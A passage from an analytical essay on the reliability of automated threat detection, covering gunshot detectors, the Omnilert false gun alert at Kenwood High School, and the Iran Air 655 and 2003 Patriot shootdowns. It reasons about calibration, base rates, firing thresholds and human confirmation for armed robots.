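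| The company catches 8 of the missed shootings | 110 | 12 | 90% |
| It sends 78 more false alerts instead | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| It sends 200 more false alerts | 302 | 20 | 94% |

A score of 90% means nine alerts for every miss. Catching one more shooting helps the company's score about as much as sending ten more false alerts, which is much easier because it only requires a lower cut-off. In section one's formula for the firing threshold, L_wrong was the loss from acting on a harmless signal. Under this contract the company loses nothing from a false alert and its score improves slightly, so the best threshold for the company is zero.

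There is no proof that the company lowered its threshold in response, but the New York figures are consistent with a lower threshold. Manhattan missed the 90% target in 8 of the 12 months of 2022, and between January and June 2023 all five boroughs exceeded it. The share of citywide alerts that police confirmed fell from 20% in July 2022 and 17% that September to between 8% and 13% in the first half of 2023. Better sensors would produce the same pattern if they picked up more distant single shots that leave little evidence, and the company says it moved and replaced sensors in Harlem. Confirmed shootings may also have been less common in those months.

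The company preferred false alarms to missed gunshots well before the target existed. Its chief executive, Ralph Clark, told WBEZ in 2017 that when reviewers were not completely sure, "we tend to err in the direction of pushing an alert out". He said that if he had to choose between the two errors, he would probably choose more false positives.

This is a defensible choice when the response is to send a patrol car. Officers in New York spent about 20 minutes on each unfounded alert and 32 minutes on each unconfirmed one, for a total of 427 hours in a month. That time matters, but a missed shooting may leave somebody bleeding in the street. If a city considers one missed shooting as bad as 50 wasted trips, it should send a car whenever the probability of gunfire is above 1/51, or about 2%.

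The same alert would be far too weak to justify a shot. It becomes dangerous when it reaches an armed person or machine as a plain report of gunfire, with no indication of how low the threshold was. If an engineer connected a detector built for dispatch to an armed robot, the robot would act as readily as a dispatcher sends a patrol, with much worse consequences if the alert was false. Sending the estimated probability of gunfire with each alert would help, if someone had checked the detector's calibration.

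A better contract would be hard to write. The police told the auditors that they were open to an improved standard but had not received a recommended one. If the city fined the company for every unconfirmed alert, the company would have a reason to suppress alerts about real single shots, which are the least likely to leave evidence. A buyer of armed robots would face a similar problem. If the buyer scores a robot only on attackers missed, its makers will set a low firing threshold, and if the buyer scores it only on mistaken shots, they may deliver one that never fires.

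### San José checks the recordings

*Annual Data Usage Report for Gunshot Detection Technology* (2024), from the City of San José, California, describes another way to judge alerts, which the city used in a 2023 trial of a Flock Safety detector. A member of the police department listened to the recording behind each alert and decided whether it was clearly a gunshot. This method doesn't depend on finding shell casings, but if a firework sounds enough like a pistol, both the detector and the listener will misidentify it.

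In the first four months or so, the detector produced 123 alerts about incidents that the police had not heard about otherwise. Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot-Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* (2024) reported that the listeners confirmed 50% of them as gunfire, judged 34% to be false and couldn't decide about the rest. Flock then recalibrated the system, and from 8 July to the end of the year the listeners confirmed 81%, rejected 7% and were unsure about 12%.

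The first figures show poor calibration. The system recorded a gunshot only if at least three devices reported at least 85% confidence, a threshold later raised to 90%. If those percentages were meant as probabilities, at least 85% of the alerts should have been right. Only 67% were, even if we assume that every undecided recording was a gunshot and add the six alerts that duplicated other reports to the total. A robot set to fire at 85% confidence would have treated all of these sounds as enough to fire.

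After recalibration, false alerts fell from 42 in 19 weeks to 9 in the next 25 weeks, while confirmed gunshots rose from 61 to 111. A higher cut-off alone would have reduced both, so the recalibrated system looks like the better detector in section one's table, which cuts false alarms without adding misses.

Two things weaken that reading. Only the first period included Independence Day, so part of the fall in false alerts probably came from fewer fireworks. The city also never measured how often the system missed gunshots, because buildings and traffic change the distance at which the devices can detect sound. It did find that the system had missed a gunshot at an intersection where one of the detectors stood.

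The detector was still useful. Over the whole trial, it was the only way police learned of more than 94% of the gunshots that listeners confirmed.

### Bangs that were not in the training data

A detector can also fail on sounds that were not in its training data. At Florida Atlantic University, Singh, Zhuang and Pawani (*Data Collection, Modeling, and Classification for Gunshot and Gunshot-like Audio Events*, 2021) trained a small neural network on a standard collection of city noises in ten categories, including gunshots, dog barks, car horns, jackhammers and street music. They then tested it on recordings of bursting plastic bags. The network classified 75% of these recordings as gunshots.

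The network made this mistake because it had to assign the sound to one of its ten categories. None was for bursting bags or for "none of these", and a bursting bag sounds more like a gun than like a dog or an air conditioner. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets in use. A robot with this classifier could feel no fear and still report a gunshot with high confidence, because the classifier was not trained on bursting bags.

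The researchers then recorded bags of four sizes in eight places, including a stairwell, an open field and an echo-free chamber. They trained a new version on equal numbers of bags and gunshots, and held back 100 recordings for testing. The better of their two versions misclassified 2 of 57 bags as gunshots and missed 4 of 43 gunshots.

That improvement is large but probably overstated. The gunshots came from the existing collection, while the researchers recorded the bags with their own microphones, so the network may have learned to distinguish the microphones as well as the sounds. Several microphones also recorded the same burst, so if the researchers divided the recordings at random, copies of one burst could have ended up in both the training set and the test set.

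Training a detector on the sound of bags also doesn't help it with other unfamiliar noises. Singh and colleagues suggest adding gunshot-like sounds one type at a time, and acknowledge that covering them all may be daunting. The sounds mistaken for gunshots would also be different outside cities. The Acoustical Society of America (2025) describes detectors for catching poachers in rainforests, which often confuse gunshots with cracking branches, falling trees and dripping water. Naveen Dhar, who is developing a new detector, plans to have a central computer check whether other microphones picked up the same sound.

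People make the reverse mistake too. Singh and colleagues mention students who survived a school shooting and at first mistook the gunfire for popping bags. A guard trained to ignore every sound that resembles a bursting bag might make the same mistake.

### Evaluations since 2025

Newer studies cover more alerts but have not settled how often ShotSpotter is right. *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (Gettleman and Kendall, 2025), which the North Carolina city commissioned from Duke University's law school, covers the system's first 18 months there. Gettleman and Kendall counted an alert as confirmed if police records contained any supporting sign, such as a shell casing, a witness, a victim or an incident report. By this generous measure, they counted as confirmed 183 of 771 alerts from ShotSpotter alone (23.7%) and 137 of 204 alerts where somebody had also called 911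 (67.2%).

A 911 call helps predict which alerts police will confirm, but the alerts without a call were not necessarily mostly false. A shooting with many rounds wakes more people and leaves more casings, so it is more likely both to prompt a call and to leave evidence. Many of the alerts without a call involved only a few rounds or were labeled "probable gunfire". Gettleman and Kendall suggest giving lower priority to single-shot alerts with no matching 911 call, and state that their data cannot establish the system's accuracy.

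Researchers reviewed ShotSpotter alerts in Cleveland from November 2020 to April 2025. Signal Cleveland reported that they found the technology largely accurate, although most alerts did not lead police to evidence, victims, suspects or witnesses. Cleveland State University's *CSU Professors Kent and Lovell Release Co-Authored 185-Page ShotSpotter Report* gives the number of alerts as 87,000 and quotes the researchers' view that a shortage of officers severely limited nearly every benefit. The shortage could also lower the confirmation rate, because officers who arrive late and search for less time will confirm fewer alerts even if the detector is just as good.

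Ramjee and Wong's figures from Detroit also seem to depend heavily on what police do. Officers recovered a firearm after 798 of 5,853 alerts, or 13.6%. In Fayetteville, police found firearms after fewer than 3% of alerts in every zone. Differences in searching, record-keeping and local gun ownership are more likely to explain the gap than the same product being several times better at recognising gunfire in Detroit. Finding a gun nearby also does not prove that anybody had just fired it. The Detroit study is still under peer review.

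Misses are easier to count when somebody has been shot, because hospitals and callers report the shooting even if the microphones miss it. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* (2024), from the same Duke centre, found that ShotSpotter sent alerts for only 26 of 52 known shootings with victims during a one-year trial. People called 911 about 50 of the 52. System failure or human error caused eight of the 26 misses, and some of the others may have involved indoor or silenced gunfire, which the system does not cover. If those 26 were the only misses that police reported, the company would still score 90% under New York's formula as long as it had sent 234 alerts, right or wrong.

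Measuring both errors properly would require bangs with known causes. A city could safely fire live rounds and set off fireworks at recorded times and places, without telling the reviewers which was which. At the 20-to-1 weighting in section one, an armed robot would need evidence with a likelihood ratio above 9,980 to justify firing. Even a detector that caught every gunshot could then wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 10,000 harmless bangs. To show this with 95% confidence, the testers would need to set off about 30,000 harmless bangs with no false alarms.

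## The school camera that reported a gun

On the evening of 20 October 2025, camera software at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, reported that a student outside the building might have a gun. The student, 16-year-old Taki Allen, was holding a bag of crisps. Safety staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but police officers still arrived 17 minutes later, pointed guns at him and handcuffed him.

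The software, Gun Detect, comes from the Virginia company Omnilert. Its mistakes, like the record of gunshot detectors, bear on the fourth premise. The Kenwood case also tests the usual safeguard against such mistakes, having a person confirm the machine's report before anybody acts on it.

### From the alert to the handcuffs

Baltimore County's schools began using Omnilert in 2023, and by spring 2024 it covered all of them. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police and a county councilman, describes the procedure. When the software flags an object, districtwide safety staff validate or cancel the alert, and call the police only if they validate it. Principals and other administrators also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

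The table below follows the statement's official timeline except for the dispatch time, which comes from the students' later lawsuit, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | The head of school safety, a safety manager and a police liaison officer review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal, Kate Smith, reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
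| 7:21 | The police send officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* puts the cancellation after the search, which contradicts this timeline.

Smith had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner quotes the report. Smith told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and hearing from the police that they had cleared the grounds. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message".

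Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, disagrees and told WMAR-2 News that Smith had overridden the cancellation (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*). The difference matters for anyone redesigning the system, because a clearer message would help a principal who missed the cancellation but would not stop one who chose to ignore it. No court has ruled on the claim. The school system seems to have been unsure of the rules. Its spokesperson first said Smith had followed protocol, then clarified that administrators should deal directly with the central safety staff, The Baltimore Banner reported.

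According to the lawsuit, at least six police cars came, and officers ordered Allen and three friends to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports the lawsuit's claim that one officer thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

### What set off the alert

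Most news outlets reported that the software had mistaken a crisp packet for a gun. The inspector general disagreed and attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand. Allen was holding something near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers at a slight angle. Matthews (2026) adds in the Newsweek article *What is Omnilalert?* that the object's reflective properties contributed. A company spokesperson also blamed the lighting on the bag. When the police showed Allen the image, he did not agree that it looked like a gun.

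These explanations are compatible. The bag was the shiny thing sticking out of his hand, but the software seems to have responded to the hand and the bag together. A detector could reasonably learn to do this, since people hold guns in characteristic ways and a hand often covers much of a pistol. But then training the software on pictures of crisp packets might not prevent the next mistake, because it could also mistake a phone held at the same angle for a gun.

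Omnilert told CBS News that the system had "operated as designed" (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*), and the schools superintendent also defended it. Omnilert's claim is probably true. After the students sued, the company told WMAR-2 News that it builds its system to send people anything that could be a firearm, because missing a real gun is "the worst possible outcome". Like ShotSpotter's maker, it has chosen a low threshold for alerts and relies on people to stop false alarms.

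### How a detector turns an image into a score

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each usually stored as three numbers for red, green and blue. Object detectors differ in design, but many pass these numbers through a neural network whose early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and whose later layers combine them into larger shapes. For many places in the image, the network produces a box, a label such as "gun" and a raw number, z, which is higher the more the contents of the box resemble the guns in its training images. A standard formula then squeezes z into a score between 0 and 1:

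score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The score is 50% if z is 0 and 90% if z is 2.2. During training, a program compares the network's output with images in which people have marked the guns. It then adjusts the network to raise the scores of the marked objects and lower those of everything else.

The alert threshold is the score above which the software reports an object, and it works like a gunshot detector's cut-off. Video gives an object many chances to exceed that score. At 15 frames a second, a student who stands in view for 10 seconds appears in 150 frames. If each frame had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a false alert, the chance of at least one would be about 1.5%. The true figure would be lower because successive frames are so alike, but still higher than for a single frame. Omnilert advertises in a press release that its high frame rate gives three to five times as many opportunities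 to detect a gun each second as rival products do. It also gives more opportunities to mistake something else for a gun, unless the software has to detect a gun in several frames before sending an alert.

A district with thousands of cameras will get many false alerts even if each camera rarely produces one. Engel claims that Baltimore County gets 12 false alerts a day. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so at that rate each camera would average one false alert about every two years.

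### Why a score of 90% did not mean a 90% chance of a gun

The lawsuit alleges that the software gave the object in Allen's hand a 90% probability of being a firearm. If the software were well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 objects with that score would be guns. But the formula above guarantees only that the score lies between 0 and 1, and networks often become overconfident because training keeps pushing the scores of objects marked as guns closer to 1.

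Engineers can correct some overconfidence by comparing the software's scores with known answers and rescaling the scores. Dividing every z by 2, for example, turns a score of 90% into 75%. The new scores reflect the software's uncertainty more accurately, but the order of the objects is unchanged, so the software is no better at distinguishing guns from crisp packets.

Rescaling also works only for conditions like those in which the engineers checked it. Suppose half the objects in their test images were guns, and the detector was perfectly calibrated on them. A score of 90% then means odds of 9 to 1. Since guns and harmless objects were equally common, all of that came from the image itself, which has a likelihood ratio of 9. Now install the same detector in a school where 1 in 10,000 of the objects it examines is a gun. The odds become 9 to 9,999, and the probability of a gun is

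9 / (9 + 9,999) = 0.0009,

or 0.09%. The display still reads 90%. For the probability to be 90% in that school, the image would need a likelihood ratio of about 90,000. This is distribution shift of a simple kind, because the guns and the harmless objects look just as they did in the test and only their proportions have changed.

Baltimore County's totals suggest that something like this happened there. Matthews reports that, according to the inspector general, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police. If both percentages apply to the same period, 10,000 flagged objects would produce 400 alerts and fewer than 4 calls to the police.

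If the software flagged only objects with scores above 50%, and those scores were well calibrated, more than half of the flagged objects would have been guns. Monitoring passed on only 4%, so the scores were far too high unless the threshold was below about 4% or monitoring discarded a great many real guns. Some of those guns might have been in the holsters of school police officers, where the software would have identified them correctly but no response was needed. Such cases are unlikely to account for most of the 96% rejection rate.

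The lawsuit goes further and alleges that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. As Matthews points out, the inspector general's figures do not quite show that, since some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The figures also do not show how often objects with a score of exactly 90% turned out to be guns. A proper calibration check would measure this, but it would be difficult in a school system where real guns almost never appear on camera.

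Connecting a score like this to a weapon would be reckless. A robot with a firing threshold of 50% would have fired at Allen. The stricter 95.2% threshold from section one would have prevented this, but a slightly shinier bag might have raised the score above that threshold.

### Objects that are dark, distant or partly hidden

The sun sets at about 6:20 p.m. in Baltimore on 20 October, so the software analysed an image taken well after sunset. In poor light a camera has to amplify a weak signal, which adds random speckle, or keep its shutter open longer, which blurs movement. A hand moving at one metre per second travels about 3 centimetres during a 1/30-second exposure.

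Cameras also capture less detail of distant objects. Suppose a camera records 1,920 pixels across a scene 30 metres wide. That is 64 pixels per metre, so a pistol 18 centimetres long spans about 12 pixels, or 6 if the hand covers half of it. Many detectors shrink the image by a factor of eight before making their first predictions, which makes the visible half of the pistol smaller than one cell of the resulting grid. The hand, the arm and the surroundings then provide most of the evidence, which fits the inspector general's finding about Allen's hand.

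The opposite error happened at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, on 22 January 2025, when the school's Omnilert system did not detect a 17-year-old's handgun. He shot and killed a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, in the cafeteria and then killed himself. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said that the positions of the shooter and the gun meant that "the weapon was not visible", according to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. He denied that the software had failed to recognise it. A school system spokesman said instead that the shooter wasn't close enough to the camera for an accurate reading. His remark comes from the complaint of an injured student who sued in May 2026, as reported in NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*.

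If Fraser is right, a lower threshold would not have helped, because the software cannot detect a gun that does not appear in the image. If the spokesman is right, a lower threshold might have caught it, but it would also have produced more alerts like Kenwood's. NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company* reports that the student's complaint alleges Omnilert knew or should have known that camera placement, distance, angle, lighting and visibility could all defeat detection. Whether a hidden gun counts as a software failure matters in court, but for the people in the cafeteria the system missed the gun either way. An armed guard robot relying on the same image would have missed it too.

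False alerts have continued since Kenwood. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250* entry points to one from Omnilert at Parkville High School in November 2025, after which students had to move. Futurism describes another, in which a system from Omnilert's competitor ZeroEyes mistook a pupil's clarinet for a gun and sent the school into lockdown. A clarinet is long, dark and narrow, so a detector trained on many images of rifles and few of clarinets can easily confuse the two, much as a gunshot detector confused bursting plastic bags with gunfire.

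A vision-language model, a newer kind of AI that can answer questions about images in words, might help as a second check. It is trained on far more kinds of object, so it could identify a crisp packet where a simpler detector can only report a gun or nothing. But it would have the same dozen pixels, and a reported confidence of 90% would need checking against real outcomes, just as a detector's score does.

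The cheapest useful test would be for staff to carry replica guns, phones, umbrellas and instruments past the school's own cameras after hours, at different distances and times of day, and record the software's score each time. If the software detected the replica gun in all of 300 independent trials, the testers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of replicas under those conditions. They would have to repeat the test after dark, because a good result at noon is weak evidence of how the software performs in the evening.

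The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) may lead to better evidence. Its interim report found that 4 of the state's 24 school systems used AI video analysis and 6 were considering it. It also noted that none of the weapon-detection systems it discussed was 100% accurate, and that alerts for non-weapons were "not uncommon". The centre planned to gather formal evaluations of accuracy and bias for a final report due by 1 December 2026.

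Tests with ordinary objects would still not cover deliberate deception. A person might hide a weapon from a camera, or make a harmless object look like a weapon to provoke a response against somebody else. The second trick is especially worrying with armed machines, because the person who arranges it can be far from the person who gets shot. Both tricks are harder if the camera image is checked against independent evidence, such as sound from a microphone or a report from a guard who walks over to look, because a trick that works on the camera may not work on the others.

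### The question of racial bias

Allen and the three friends whom police detained with him are Black. The inspector general had also received complaints that the software targeted students of colour. The investigation concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias", on the grounds that the software considers only a moving object and not a person's race or gender.

That reasoning rules out software that uses race directly, but not software that makes more mistakes about some people than others. For instance, a dark object in a dark-skinned hand at night may leave so little contrast that the detector cannot find the edge between them. Investigators could test for this by filming people with different skin tones holding the same objects in the same light and comparing the false alerts. The news accounts of the investigation do not mention such a comparison.

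Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, was not persuaded. He told WMAR-2 News that the system would not produce a false positive for a white woman walking her dog on the school grounds, but would for a Black person doing the same. The staged test could check that claim. He also asked whether the principal would have contacted the authorities if Allen and his teammates had been white. No test of the software could answer that question, because it is about people's decisions.

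### Human confirmation

At least three sets of people handled the alert before the police set out, and they disagreed. Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image and passed it on. The three officials recognised a bag of crisps, according to the lawsuit, and cancelled the alert. Smith then looked at the video and reported it. Human confirmation therefore worked at the step meant to decide the matter, but Omnilert's staff had already failed to remove the false alert, and Smith revived it after it was cancelled.

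The monitoring staff were probably applying a lower standard than the officials. Omnilert advertises that its monitors can verify a weapon in as little as three seconds, and their job is to remove the obvious mistakes without dismissing a real gun. Their approval therefore meant something like "this should be checked". A recipient who doesn't know this can think a person has already confirmed the gun.

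Smith enlarged the image to check it, so her mistake doesn't look like simple automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. But enlarging the image made it easier to miss the message that the alert had been cancelled. The lawsuit says that she sent a screenshot to the school's police officer, who forwarded it to the precinct. A screenshot doesn't update, so it couldn't show them the cancellation. By the time the first officer arrived, the possible gun in a blurry image was being described as a person "with a weapon".

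The lawsuit also claims that the responding officers had the picture but did not review it before drawing their guns. If so, they could have provided one more human check. The police told The Baltimore Banner that their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had.

Fifteen people received the original alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The Maryland Center for School Safety describes sending alerts to several people as redundancy, and it does protect against a missed alert if the main reviewer is away from the phone. But if any recipient can call in the police, each added recipient also makes an unnecessary response to a false alert more likely. Suppose each of the 15 would mistakenly act on 1 in 10,000 cancelled alerts. Over 4,000 cancelled alerts, they would cause about six unnecessary police responses, even if the official reviewers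 never made a mistake.

Training might lower that rate, but there seems to have been little of it. School officials told investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but the officials had no attendance records to prove it. The inspector general recommended training twice a year and a review of how many people receive alerts.

### What would have stopped the police response

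Omnilert says that everyone who received the alert was also notified of the cancellation, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". But the school system sent the cancellation as a separate text message, which Smith did not notice. A safer system would change the alert itself. Anyone who opened the link at 7:17 would then have seen the word "cancelled" across the video, even after zooming in. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone views alerts in the same format, which would be a step towards such a system.

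The system should also record who has acknowledged a cancellation and keep contacting those who have not. This would still miss people who received the alert second-hand, like the officers on their way to Kenwood. The inspector general found that the school system loses control of alerts once the police are involved, WMAR-2 News reported. One remedy is to give every alert a number and require the police dispatcher to look up its current status before sending anyone. A dispatcher who did so at 7:21 would have learned that three officials had cancelled the Kenwood alert 15 minutes earlier. A principal who still thought the officials were wrong could call them, as Baltimore County now tells its administrators to do. The students want a court to bar the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according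 to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation* page.

An armed robot would need a stricter design because it could act within seconds. Suppose it warned its operators and then fired after 30 seconds unless somebody stopped it. The officials at Kenwood took between one and two minutes to reach the correct decision, which would have been too late. If the robot had to wait for a person's approval, it would not have fired, because nobody with the authority to approve it did so.

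An operator may also approve firing and then notice the crisp packet. The message withdrawing approval may get lost, just as the cancellation did. Engineers can avoid depending on that message by making each approval expire after a few seconds unless the operator renews it. If the radio link fails, the approval runs out and the robot holds fire. Engineers call this design fail-safe because a breakdown leaves the machine in its less dangerous state.

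A robot that can't fire when it loses contact is less dangerous for someone like Allen, but if the gunman is real, the robot will stand there while he shoots. A buyer worried about that may ask for an exception that lets the robot fire on its own when the link breaks, and the decision would again depend on a score that no one has checked.

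## Two air-defence errors: Iran Air 655 and the Patriot batteries of 2003

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In all three shootings, the crews believed they were firing at an attacker.

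The Vincennes's radar system tracked the airliner correctly, but the crew, in the middle of a gun battle, reported something different. In 2003 the Patriot system misclassified friendly aircraft, and people accepted the classification. The first case therefore seems to favour replacing frightened people with machines and the second seems to count against it, but the official investigations only partly support either reading.

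### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and comments by two of his superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe. Fogarty's team compared the crew's memories with data tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system. Aegis tracks aircraft by radar and shows their course, altitude and identity signals on the crew's consoles.

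Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10:17 a.m. local time, 27 minutes late. By then the Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes. Iran's airlines shared the airport with its air force, and the ship's crew knew that Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Intelligence reports had also warned of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday.

Aegis detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away. As it crossed the coast, an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy", apparently following a standing instruction. The crew then tried to identify it using identification friend or foe (IFF). In IFF, a ship or battery sends a radio query and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. Airliners reply in Mode III, which military aircraft can also use. Mode II is only for military aircraft.

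Flight 655 sent the Mode III code 6760 from take-off until the missiles hit it. But about three minutes into the flight, the ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode II code on his display that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14, and another crew member added that label to the large screens in front of the captain.

Captain Rogers told his superiors that unless the aircraft turned, he intended to fire when it was 20 miles away. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. At 20 miles he held fire because his crew had not detected electronic emissions confirming that it was a fighter. The aircraft kept coming and did not answer the ship's warnings. Then Rogers heard that it was descending, though it was in fact still climbing. He fired two missiles when it was 10 miles away, and they hit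 it at 13,500 feet.

Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to listen to the international distress frequency. The ship's warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

### A climb that the crew remembered as a descent

The tapes and the crew's accounts differ on almost everything that made the aircraft look dangerous.

| | Aegis data | What crew members reported or later remembered |
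|---|---|---|
| Identity signal | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, linked to F-14s |
| Altitude at 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| Altitude at 10 miles, when the first missile left | 12,950 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet |
| Speed near the end | about 380 knots | 445 knots |

Some of the crew were using the correct altitudes. Successive radio warnings to the aircraft gave its altitude as 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet, all matching the Aegis data. The ship broadcast the last figure when the aircraft was 20 miles away. About a minute later, the petty officer who coordinated tactical information was telling the captain's team that the aircraft was descending.

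Some of the low figures are probably false memories. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty's team found that the airliner was at that altitude 33 seconds after a missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea. Other crew members remembered the same number, perhaps because they saw it then or heard it from each other. The ship's written report that day repeated it. Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then told the public that the aircraft had been diving between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

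But false memories formed afterwards cannot explain why Rogers received reports of a descent before he fired. After consulting a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. Once the information coordinator was convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, he seems to have distorted later information to fit an attack. The investigators called this "scenario fulfillment", the term that Arkin later used in his case for robots. It goes further than the bias shift in anxious police officers, because here expectation seems to have changed the evidence itself.

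The mistake then spread because people trusted each other. Rogers's chief adviser on air defence passed on the report of a descent without looking at the console in front of him, where he could have read the correct altitude. He testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. This was almost the reverse of automation bias, since he trusted his colleagues instead of checking the machine.

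Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation. The coordinator may have called out only the aircraft's distance, which others took for its altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers on his screen. This fits his report of a descent of about 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly the rate you get if you take distances of 12, 11 and 10 miles for thousands of feet. It also fits his memory of the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. A calm crew could make the same mistake, but it would probably have been more likely to notice that the screens showed a climb.

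The F-14 label probably began with a real signal, a Mode II reply that several operators remembered. The supervisor's display picked up replies from a small area that he had set around the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas, and that area did not move with the aircraft. For almost 90 seconds he was querying the airport while the airliner flew towards the ship. Unusual atmospheric conditions could have let the ship receive a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. A robot relying on that display would have received the same false identification, whether or not it could panic. But the main Aegis computer, which matched each reply to a particular aircraft, recorded no Mode II reply from the airliner.

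### Would the correct altitude have saved the airliner?

Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had used only the information from his computer system, he "might not have engaged". Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe disagreed that the errors were critical. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Even at 13,000 feet and nine miles away, it could have attacked.

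This is a disagreement about the firing threshold. Suppose Rogers thought an attack was 50% likely before he heard anything about altitude, and that a descent is ten times as likely from an attacker as from an airliner, and a climb ten times as likely from an airliner. A report of a descent would then raise the probability of an attack to 91%, and a report of a climb would lower it to 9%. If he considered a mistaken shot and a missed attack equally bad, his threshold would be 50%, and a correct report of a climb would have saved the airliner. If he considered a missed attack 20 times as bad, his threshold would be 4.8%, and he would have fired either way.

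Crowe was in effect saying that the threshold was very low because the Navy wanted it low. After an attack on another American ship, USS Stark, in 1987, the Navy had revised its rules and stressed that captains did not "have to be shot at before responding". A machine with the same threshold would have been no safer for the airliner. A program that carried out Rogers's original plan would have fired at 20 miles, about a minute and a half before he did.

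The crew's recent experience also made it hard to judge how likely an attack was. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only 2 to airliners. Yet well over 1,000 commercial flights crossed the area each week. Neither figure gives the right base rate, because aircraft that a ship challenges already look suspicious. The most useful base rate would cover aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas, which had ten airline flights scheduled that day and had been sending out F-14 patrols. The crew checked the airline timetable, but the flight was late.

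The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, provides a rough comparison. Its captain saw the aircraft at about 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. He considered how far it would pass from his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of electronic emissions and previous flights. Two of his crew remembered identifying it as an airliner, though the officer they said they told did not remember hearing this. The Sides was not fighting gunboats, so its crew had less to fear. But the aircraft was also not flying straight at the Sides, so even someone who felt no fear would have had good reason to see it as less of a threat.

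### A Tornado that matched the profile of a missile

Patriot is an American ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes how one battery shot down a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait.

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado had just begun its descent. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. It seemed to be coming directly at them, and they had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

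The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile from its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they were meant to cover the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available around the world, and the jet met them as it began to descend. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

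Criteria for identifying missiles that Iraq didn't have could only add false alarms, so narrowing those criteria would have reduced protection very little if the intelligence about Iraq's weapons was right. The choice would be harder for a battery facing a less familiar enemy.

A reply in Mode 4, an encrypted military form of IFF, would have prevented the misclassification. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's transponder was not replying. The most likely cause was a power failure, which might not have triggered a warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the transponder before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission.

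All coalition aircraft also used the unencrypted Mode 1, but the battery did not have the Mode 1 codes loaded. The board counted this as a contributory factor. But if the transponder had lost all power, it probably couldn't have replied in Mode 1 either.

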